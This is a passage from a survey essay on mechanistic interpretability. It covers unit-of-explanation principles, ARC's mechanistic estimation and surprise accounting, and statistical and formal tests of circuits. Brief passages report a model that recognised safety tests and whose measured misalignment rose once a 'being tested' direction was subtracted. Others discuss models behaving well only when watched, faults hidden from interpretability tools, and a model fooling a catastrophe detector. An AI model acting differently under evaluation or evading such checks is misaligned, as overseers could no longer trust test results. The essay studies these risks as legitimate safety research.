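Hu and colleagues propose that researchers stop assuming a unit of explanation at the outset. A method that looks for heads will return heads, so its results don't show that the network is organised that way. They recommend that researchers state the behaviour precisely and then test the proposed unit against its neighbours. If a single neuron seems to carry some information, they should check whether the other neurons can still perform the computation without it. If a large population seems to carry it, they should check whether a few neurons are enough.

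This is one of five principles. The others are to check that the network uses the information found in it, determine what each part computes, work out how the parts depend on one another, and look for what stays the same across seeds, training and models. The last step may lead researchers to go back and choose a different unit. All five come with the warning that every result depends partly on how it was measured.

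Hu and colleagues draw these lessons from neuroscience, where the unit of explanation changed in a similar sequence. Researchers first explained recognition by single cells that respond to things like faces, then by patterns across many cells, and later by how those patterns change over time. Experiments forced some of these shifts. For example, researchers could still tell from activity in the prefrontal cortex which task an animal was doing after excluding the cells individually selective for the task.

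Another of their cases closely resembles the OR network. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both sides of a region of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but it didn't recover when they silenced both. The two sides are partly redundant, and either can restore the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by silencing only one side.

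The parallel with neuroscience is limited because a brain cell is a physical object that exists whatever theory a neuroscientist holds, while a sparse-autoencoder feature exists only because someone trained an autoencoder. Interpretability researchers therefore have more units to choose from and fewer outside checks on their choice, which makes the proposal more useful to them but harder to carry out.

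### Whether findings can accumulate

A sceptic might say that a field can't build on its findings if its basic unit is always open to revision. Researchers would have to redraw every map whenever the unit changed, and they couldn't combine a map of heads with a map of features. The evidence on autoencoders partly supports this objection. Nearly half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment failed their standard for stability, so a catalogue of labelled features from one training run is a poor basis for later work.

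Experimental results are more durable. Knocking out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small barely lowers the correct name's lead, and any later account has to predict this, even if it doesn't treat heads as units. Some larger patterns have also lasted. The finding that modular addition networks place numbers on circles has survived every revision of the proposed algorithm, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that circuits in language models can keep the same algorithm during training even as the heads that carry it out change.

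The more serious danger is that leaving the unit open lets researchers explain away any failed test. If a claim about one head fails, they can always reply that the true mechanism spans several heads, and then that it lies in some direction no one has looked for yet. Treating the unit as a hypothesis avoids this only if researchers say in advance which result would count against it. Hu and colleagues say the search needn't cover every possible level, but they give no rule for when to stop.

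A new unit of explanation should also explain why the old one worked as well as it did. The decomposition of GPT-2 small's weights partly does this for the indirect-object circuit, because it finds components that underlie the known groups of heads. The waves could similarly explain the heuristics for addition, but someone would have to show that the neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics are the ones that read Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

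## Full understanding as a measurable quantity, and whether to aim for it

Researchers who disagree about whether to describe a network in terms of heads, features or pieces of weight matrices could still agree on how to score the finished explanation, and ARC proposes a way to do so. For ARC, an explanation is any mechanistic estimate of the loss that the network was trained to minimise, meaning an estimate deduced from the network's weights instead of measured on examples. In practice ARC mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

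### Deducing accuracy instead of sampling it

Researchers usually estimate a network's accuracy by running it on random inputs and counting the correct answers. This assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how strictly a mechanistic estimate avoids that assumption. Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs, a rough look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling gives an average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, because the 100 checks count as evidence about only those 100 inputs.

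That seems unreasonable, since 100 identical outputs are obviously not a coincidence. ARC replies that a network that always outputs 1 must have a short structural reason for doing so, and that the estimate should move to 1 only once someone has supplied that reason.

A compact proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, while a mechanistic estimate treats it as random until someone points out a pattern. When ARC tried mechanistic estimates on the transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, the estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds had, but unlike the bounds, they have no guarantee.

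ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule, stated in a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour, whether of the whole model or of any component. The rule also allows very poor estimates. For example, if a network chooses among ten options, 10 percent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC therefore grades mechanistic estimates in two ways.

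### Error for a given amount of compute

Averaging $N$ random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by $N$. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well for about the same compute, if it is given a suitable explanation of the network that is not much longer than the list of weights. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

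As first stated, it had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. ARC closed it by splitting each input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$, and requiring good estimates of the average over $x$ for randomly chosen contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\right]$$

Here $M$ is the network's output and $G$ is the estimate. If there are enough possible contexts, a short explanation cannot contain a list of answers.

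### Surprise accounting

The other measure is how surprising the network's performance remains given the explanation, in bits. The total surprise is this remaining surprise plus the surprise of the explanation itself, which is how many things the researcher checked that could have come out otherwise. ARC illustrates this measure with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 input combinations.

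| Explanation | Bits spent on checks | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The final explanation removes all the surprise, because "A or not A" is always true.

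ARC judges whether 23 bits is the best possible total by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that produced the circuit. Picking one candidate out of $2^k$ takes $k$ bits of optimisation. If an explanation's total surprise is no more than the number of bits used to select the network, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls the network fully understood. By this standard, a lookup table is an adequate explanation of memorised facts unless a shorter one exists.

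The number of bits needed to identify the OR gate depends on which alternatives are considered. It takes 1 bit if the only other possibility is AND, and 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates are allowed.

### A network with ten parameters

ARC's clearest example is an *AlgZoo* network trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a list of two, that is the position of the smaller number. The network has two neurons and reads $x_0$, then $x_1$. Two weights feed each number into the neurons, four carry the neurons' values from one step to the next, and four produce the logits.

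Rescaling the neurons gives an exactly equivalent network whose input weights are $+1$ and $-1$. After both numbers have gone in, the neurons hold

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - u x_0), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; v x_0 - x_1)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the sizes of two of the four carrying weights if $x_0$ is positive, and of the other two if it is negative. The second position's lead over the first is

$$\Delta = c_2 h_2 - c_1 h_1$$

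with $c_1$ and $c_2$ positive. The lead should be positive when $x_1$ is the smaller number.

If $u$ and $v$ were exactly 1 and $c_1$ equalled $c_2$, the lead would be proportional to $x_0 - x_1$ and the network would never be wrong. ARC built such a network by hand. In the trained network, the weights only approximately satisfy these conditions, so the lead is a different linear function of the inputs depending on which neurons are active. Each sign of $x_0$ has three cases, which makes six regions.

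| Active neurons | Lead of the second position | Regions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | $c_1(u x_0 - x_1)$ | 2 | Always right |
| Only the second | $c_2(v x_0 - x_1)$ | 2 | Always right |
| Both | $(c_1u + c_2v)\,x_0 - (c_1+c_2)\,x_1$ | 2 | Right unless the numbers are nearly equal |

Errors are possible only where both neurons are active. There the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ agree to about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. The line on which the network switches its answer therefore has a slope that differs from 1 by 1/2,048, which tilts it by half that much in radians. This happens in two regions, so the wedges of wrong answers cover 1/2,048 of a radian altogether, out of the $2\pi$ in a full circle. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in every direction, so the error rate is

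$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find it.

The surprise given this explanation is close to zero, because the calculation is nearly exact. The checks cost 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of the four carrying weights is larger or smaller than 1
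- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active neuron
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the two other regions, at 11 bits each

The middle item looks redundant because, in a region with one active neuron, the ratio of the coefficients is $u$ or $v$, and ARC had already counted the bits for comparing those weights with 1. A stricter count would come to 36 bits.

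The comparison with optimisation is looser still. ARC judges that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the amount of optimisation applied in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Nobody measured that amount separately. Its firm upper limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. ARC's verdict of full understanding is believable for a network this simple, but it relies on a judgement about training as well as on the bit calculation.

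### Where the method stops working

Checking every region is brute force, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for this network, and the resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less confident of this than it is for the smaller one.

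The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and answers correctly 95.3 percent of the time. ARC decoded five of its neurons from their weights. Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number (or zero, if no earlier number was positive), and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the sequence 0.5, 2, 1, their values go from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.5) to (2, 0).

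Neuron 7 uses this pair to compute how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 make the same comparison with one earlier number left out. These "leave-one-out" maxima help here because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time.

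ARC calls its explanation incomplete, although the researchers decoded part of the network, identified a sensible algorithm and used it to build a more accurate network. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC has not deciphered. The hand-built network has 22 neurons, six more than the trained one, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to counterparts in it. The descriptions of the five decoded neurons are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how the errors build up over ten steps. As a result, ARC cannot deduce the 95.3 percent figure, or even estimate it as well as sampling does.

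ARC issued a public challenge to do so. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered networks.

Readers who took up the challenge have described more of the network. One fitted four neurons with a formula that explained about 99 percent of the variance in their activity, using the largest number so far, the second-largest and the time since the largest arrived. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so the 11 undecoded ones matter. But these accounts rely partly on correlations the readers observed by running the network, and an estimate in ARC's sense requires deriving those correlations from the weights. No one seems to have posted an estimate that meets the challenge.

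ARC's progress in 2026 has been on untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights. The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the means, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations layer by layer. If the layers have width $n$ and the network is wide enough, the algorithm needs about $1/n$ as much computation as sampling to reach the same error. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation, but it often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code.

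ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies the same strategy, alternating exact steps with simplifications, to other random quantities. ARC also opened a contest. Henry (2026) submitted a way to keep the layer-by-layer method stable in much deeper networks, described in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*.

The method depends on the weights being random. Training can make a particular high-order correlation important, and the algorithm would ignore it. ARC hopes to supply the missing information as "advice" collected during training, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it has a record of how training went. However, ARC acknowledges in its overview that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of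 how to identify such structure.

### Whether predicting accuracy is understanding

A random network performs no task, so it contains no algorithm to discover, yet ARC can estimate its average output better than sampling can. Beating sampling is therefore not sufficient for understanding in the ordinary sense. ARC doesn't claim that it is, and reserves the term "full understanding" for surprise accounting, which it considers harder.

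A good estimate could also be unreadable, and ARC expects this for large networks. It says the explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will read it and no person has to. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

Conversely, insight that doesn't produce an estimate doesn't improve the score. Knowing about the leave-one-out maxima let ARC build a better network, which most people would count as understanding. It seems best to read ARC's definition as a test of completeness, not intelligibility. As a test of completeness, it has an advantage over faithfulness scores. The estimate has to reproduce the network's error rate, so a researcher cannot pass by finding a circuit that outperforms the network.

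Like a faithfulness score, though, the estimate covers only one behaviour on one set of inputs, and errors within it can cancel.

### The case for settling for less

Most researchers don't work to ARC's standard, and some have concluded that nobody should expect to reach it. Neel Nanda, who wrote with coauthors in 2023 that they had fully reverse-engineered the modular addition networks, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should be useful enough, if other safety methods fill the gaps. That December, his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering.

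The team gave several reasons for thinking the goal is out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret, and models that use tools over long conversations run far more complicated processes than those behind a single prediction. Inherently interpretable models remain too expensive at the scale of leading systems. The team suspects that networks contain some understandable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that almost nobody has made progress on.

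Google DeepMind also argues that partial understanding has already been useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0 percent, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Without identifying a circuit, researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind concedes in a footnote that the direction might also represent concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it induced the behaviour. It doubts that this happened, but a fuller explanation of the direction would settle the question.

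Google DeepMind recommends judging all interpretability work, including the ambitious kind, by results on concrete tasks rather than by approximation error. It describes ambitious work as "one bet among several" and doesn't ask others to stop pursuing it.

Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse transformers, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working after a change in AI design if people know why it works.

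Gao's position on measurement is nearly the opposite of Google DeepMind's. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which he takes as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress by passing harder tests. As evidence of progress, he contrasts the two dozen heads of the indirect-object circuit with sparse-model circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. He acknowledges that the sparse models were trained to be simpler, which weakens the comparison considerably.

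When ARC released *AlgZoo* in January 2026, it argued that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models compared with partially understanding very complex ones. Language models can easily do the *AlgZoo* tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the *AlgZoo* networks.

Later, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) criticized the proposed scoring, arguing that once interpretability has to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, researchers will keep the methods that win and drop the ones that produced understanding. This is a fair warning about incentives, but Google DeepMind allows tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model or predicting which small change to a prompt will change the model's behaviour.

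### What an unexplained remainder could hide

The main safety argument for full understanding is that a partial explanation can miss behaviour that is rare and catastrophic. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in a million. A test on 10,000 inputs will probably miss it, and its effect on average performance is negligible. An explanation that accounts for 99.9 percent of the model's behaviour could also miss a thousand mechanisms this rare. If a model behaves well only while it is being tested, the evidence would be in the unexplained remainder.

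Knowing a network's structure could help most with estimating rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. In the random MLPs, ARC's method sometimes had an error below 30 percent even for probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect.

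The product is reliable only if the conditions are independent. If training had linked them, it could be far too low. ARC's overview therefore calls for a breakdown into pieces that are both simple and unable to "conspire", which is the hard part in a trained network.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied that full human understanding can't rule out a hidden mechanism either. To be sure that no structure in the network invalidates an answer, a person would have to take in all of the network's detail, which is impossible. If supporters of the ambitious goal accept strong but uncertain arguments instead, they added, that goal is hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to Gao's version of the goal, but it doesn't apply to ARC's, where an algorithm does the reading instead of a person.

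ARC's version has a different difficulty. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no method of studying the finished network would work. ARC therefore proposes to record structure as it forms during training. There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles weights this way, but ARC wants guarantees that hold even in the worst case. It has not yet shown that the recording works.

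Another commenter on Gao's post argued against partial methods because models' faults can end up hidden from them. Developers who use an interpretability tool to train or select models favour models whose faults the tool misses, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to keep some tools out of training, and doing that doesn't require a complete explanation of the model.

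Even a full understanding of a model's accuracy would not show whether the model is safe. A mechanism that acts on one input in $10^{18}$ changes accuracy by at most that fraction, so an explanation could omit it and still leave almost no surprise about accuracy. ARC plans to avoid this problem by estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, but that requires both a program that can recognise a catastrophe and a usable description of the inputs the model will receive. ARC expects any such program to be imperfect, and a model more capable than the program might fool it.

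The safety argument therefore supports aiming for a reliable estimate of how often a trained model will do a specified kind of harm, which is a narrower aim than understanding everything. This is the kind of concrete task with a measurable result that Google DeepMind's team asks for, although the team is wary of toy models because they may have quirks that larger ones lack. The largest *AlgZoo* network on which ARC has reported roughly matching sampling has 32 parameters.

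## What experiments can establish about a claimed explanation

ARC wants to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights. Most circuit research relies instead on experiments with a limited number of prompts. These experiments can support a claim only if it is precise enough for some result to contradict it. "GPT-2 small uses three attention heads to identify the indirect object" is too vague, because almost any result would fit some meaning of "uses". A testable version has to specify six things.

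| What to state | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small, with the weights OpenAI released |
| Inputs | Pairs of sentences that differ only in which of two names is repeated, built from 12 templates and 149 names |
| Behaviour | Which of the two names the model prefers as the next word |
| Units | Attention heads, at the last token |
| Tolerance | For some set of at most three heads, copying their outputs from one sentence into the other switches the model's answer on more than 90 percent of pairs |
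| What would refute it | Every set of at most three heads switches the answer on 90 percent of pairs or fewer |

The testable version describes an experiment in *The price of knowing how a network computes* by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the He and colleagues who studied modular addition.

The choice of intervention matters as much as the choice of inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. He then swapped neurons' values between two images, in both the original and compressed networks, and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 99 percent of the time when each neuron had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and 69 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent. The claim that the compressed network is faithful therefore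 has a definite meaning only if it specifies how severe the swaps are.

### How many interventions a claim costs

A researcher who keeps adding prompts and stops when the result looks good will sometimes stop at a result that is good only by chance. Asiaee uses confidence bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks the result. In GPT-2 small, he restored the normal outputs of only three name-mover heads while the model read an altered sentence. After 110 samples, he could certify with 95 percent confidence that these heads recover at least 90 percent of the correct name's lead on average. The score counts any recovery above 100 percent as exactly 100, so it can't be used to detect a circuit that outperforms the network. Asiaee also warns that his method makes the estimate of a score reliable but doesn't establish that the score captures the true mechanism.

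He and colleagues ask which claims an experiment can certify at all. By a certificate they mean a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it if it is false. The cost depends on how well the experiment can distinguish the real network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. They call this the information distance:

$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \text{KL}\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

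Here $\theta$ is the real mechanism, $\theta'$ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and $P^a$ is the distribution of results from intervention $a$. The researcher chooses $w_a$, the share of trials that use intervention $a$, to distinguish $\theta$ as well as possible from the $\theta'$ that is hardest to rule out.

If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. If it is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

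$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the numerator is about 3, so a distance of 0.1 means at least 30 interventions and a distance of 0.001 means at least 3,000.

He and colleagues built two networks, each with four noisy units, for which the distance is exactly zero. In one, every unit receives input from the other three. In the other, each unit after the first copies the one before it. The output two steps after an input has the same distribution in both, so someone who only sets the input and reads that output can never learn which network it is. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

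For the claim about three heads, the distance $D^*$ depends on how far the best set is above the threshold. If the best three heads switch the answer on 98 percent of pairs, $D^*$ is about 0.051 and the test needs at least about 58 interventions. If they switch it on 91 percent, the minimum is about 5,200. Real tests show a similar contrast. In one small language model, He and colleagues needed 100 interventions to certify a set of heads for recalling capital cities, which worked 97.3 percent of the time. In another, they needed 14,093 for a set that worked 90.7 percent of the time.

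### The smallest set of heads that is enough

He and colleagues tested each head individually and every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, as well as all 16,384 subsets of its 14 most influential heads, on 2,048 sentence pairs. The smallest set that passed the 90 percent threshold had three heads. They repeated the tests on five models with the same architecture that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. In each of these, the smallest passing set had two heads, and only one pair passed. All six models choose the right name at least 98.9 percent of the time, so measuring their accuracy would not reveal this difference.

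The five retrained models share a training recipe that differs from GPT-2 small's, so the recipe could explain the gap between three heads and two. But random seeds alone can produce such gaps. Among ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their seed, the smallest set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set that the search found had five heads.

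A circuit's size can also change during training while performance hardly does. In one Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent from step 20,000 onwards, but the share of prompts on which the best single head could switch the answer fell from a peak of 93 percent to 29 percent. The smallest set found grew from one head to five. A fixed threshold turns such gradual changes into jumps in circuit size, so a researcher who reports the size should also report how close the other candidates came to the threshold.

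Small samples are unreliable near the threshold. If a set actually works on 89.5 percent of pairs, it will appear to pass a 90 percent threshold in more than a third of samples of 100. He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point. A researcher who relied only on the pass rate in the sample would have asserted such claims 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent with 2,000. Using their certificates, He and colleagues never asserted such a claim in 3,600 tests on these language models.

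They then tried the method on seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded each claim and its predicted cost before testing it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the cost fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of these. The accuracy of the predictions is more impressive than the success rate, which is high in large part because they recorded a claim only if a pilot experiment had already found a set of heads above the threshold.

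### Why a sufficient set is not a complete explanation

Showing that a task needs at most three heads takes only one set of three that works, but showing that no smaller set is enough requires evidence against every smaller set. In the larger models, He and colleagues needed roughly a thousand interventions to rule out all single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out all pairs. They established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. One model with 1.5 billion parameters recalls capitals with two heads, whereas the models in the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need three.

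Completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense is also a claim about every set of heads that researchers could remove from a circuit. The published circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million such sets. Researchers would have to collect evidence on each one or find an argument that covers many at once.

Passing the test also requires much less of the heads than explaining the behavior would. He and colleagues replace head outputs only at the last token and leave the rest of the model running. By that point, earlier heads and MLP layers have determined which name is repeated, and the copied outputs contain the result. Copying them can therefore change the answer without showing how the model computed that result. A sufficient set of heads can also leave out backups.

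### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit has been removed, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
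- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" applied tests of equivalence, independence and minimality to six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had built to carry out a known program, and these had the properties expected of an ideal circuit. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for completing a phrase with a later year, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three tests.

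Despite these failures, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the other, without much loss of faithfulness. The result for the indirect-object circuit partly reflects different definitions of minimality. Wang and colleagues' definition would keep a connection to a backup head that looks useless while the name movers are working.

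Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than a certificate. A circuit passes unless the test detects a difference, so it can pass because the sample was too small, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real differences. A certificate requires positive evidence for the claim, which too small a sample would not provide.

Another worry is that the circuit depends on which example prompts the researcher happened to choose. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a search many times, each time on a random part of the example set. They keep a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision and leave it out of the circuit. If each run drops every example with probability $p$, the decisions they do make are guaranteed,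 with high confidence, to survive any

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.9$, that is four changes. If each run drops only half the examples, the formula gives zero whatever the threshold, so a useful guarantee requires searches on small remnants of the data.

The stable circuits had up to 80 percent fewer components than ordinary ones and were often more accurate, including on unfamiliar kinds of images. But a stable circuit can still be incomplete, because the search may miss the same backup head every time. Selecting for stability could even make a circuit less complete. Suppose heads A and B can each perform the same function, and the search keeps A on about half of the samples and B on the rest. The procedure of Anani and colleagues would then leave out both, because neither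 appears in enough of the runs.

### Guarantees for every input in a range

Tests on sampled inputs can miss failures on inputs that weren't sampled. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) feed the same input to a network and to a copy containing only the circuit. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every input close to a given image. These proofs bound the difference between the circuit's output and the network's, whereas a compact proof bounds the network's accuracy.

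Across four image tasks, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits chosen by sampling stayed close to the network over the whole range. When Hadad and colleagues required a proof before removing each component, all of the circuits stayed close, and they were only slightly larger. On one of the tasks, finding a circuit this way took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. A similar method covers a range of replacement values for the components outside the circuit, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of ablation. So far it works only on small vision networks.

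Even a guarantee for every possible input may not single out one circuit. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network that takes two binary inputs and combines the outputs of six components with XOR ($\oplus$). Components 1 to 6 compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. Equal terms cancel, so the network's output is always $x_2$. Each circuit below gives the right output on all four inputs, and each is minimal in a different sense.

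| Components kept | Sense in which the circuit is minimal |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | At least one component is indispensable (here, component 1) |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one component breaks the circuit, though removing both 2 and 3 does not |
| 2, 4 | Removing any one or more components breaks it |
| 1 | No working circuit has fewer components |

The last two circuits share no components and describe different computations, one copying $x_2$ and the other recovering it from $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$. The smallest circuit also passes Wang and colleagues' completeness test, even though it omits components that affect the output, because the effects of those components cancel out.

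### What no general method can do

The difficulty of finding a circuit depends on which kind of minimality a researcher wants. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studied this for networks made of ordinary neurons. Deciding whether a network has a circuit below a given size that reproduces its output on a single input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs puts the problem in a class that is probably harder.

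Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest remains intractable in general under all five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. The problem also remains intractable for shallow networks. Similar results hold for finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output, and for checking redundancy, meaning whether a behaviour survives the loss of any small set of neurons from a given group. Checking redundancy becomes manageable if the group is small.

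The weakest kind of minimality is easy to achieve. If a network's components are removed in a fixed order until none are left, the behaviour is intact at the start and gone at the end, so at some step a single removal must destroy it. Repeatedly halving the range of steps finds such a removal in about ten checks for 1,000 components. The circuit just before that removal works and contains one component known to be indispensable, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that fast search methods such as ACDC succeed mainly at this easier problem, which would help explain why Shi and colleagues found so many removable connections.

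*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) offers a practical definition of reverse engineering. Under its definition, people have reverse-engineered a system if they can use a summary of limited length to work out the smallest set of changes that would make the system behave in a desired way. The length limit stops them from simply storing the answer for every behavior someone might want. The definition comes from neuroscience, where a doctor may want to treat addiction by altering as little of the brain as possible.

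For systems whose parts can take infinitely many values, no algorithm can always find the smallest repair, meaning the smallest set of changes that makes the system behave as desired. Such systems can run any computer program. An algorithm that always found the smallest repair would return "no changes" exactly when the system already behaved as desired, so it could decide whether any given program has a particular behaviour. Rice's theorem shows that this is impossible.

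### Why particular networks can still be understood

The undecidability result doesn't apply to a network running on a real computer, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Gurushankar and Grover prove that systems whose parts have finitely many values are no more powerful than finite automata, a much simpler kind of machine. They also give examples in which the repair is easy to find, such as the wiring diagram of the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies. There, a single repair that changes exactly four outputs must be two layers back from any of them, so someone who knows the layout doesn't need to search for it.

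The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues apply to finite networks, but they describe the worst case. They show that any efficient method fails on some networks, but not whether training produces such networks. Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, although they thought the evidence so far suggested that real networks are not conveniently structured. They also point out that researchers can translate the single-input problem into a logic puzzle for which good solvers already exist.

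Hadad and colleagues looked for small groups of components such that every working circuit includes at least one member of each group. A working circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set that contains a member of every group. Finding that set is an NP-complete problem, but a standard solver handled it. In some runs their circuit was exactly that size, which proves that no working circuit is smaller. The argument requires that adding components never makes a working circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions that ensure this, but ordinary faithfulness scores don't. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that push against the right answer, so adding them to a circuit can lower its score.

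Exhaustive search is also practical when the circuit being sought has only a few heads. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 sets of three, few enough to check directly. But they form more than $10^{28}$ sets of 26, the size of the published circuit, so exhaustive search could not show that a circuit of that size is the smallest that works.

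## Research objects that are never fully known

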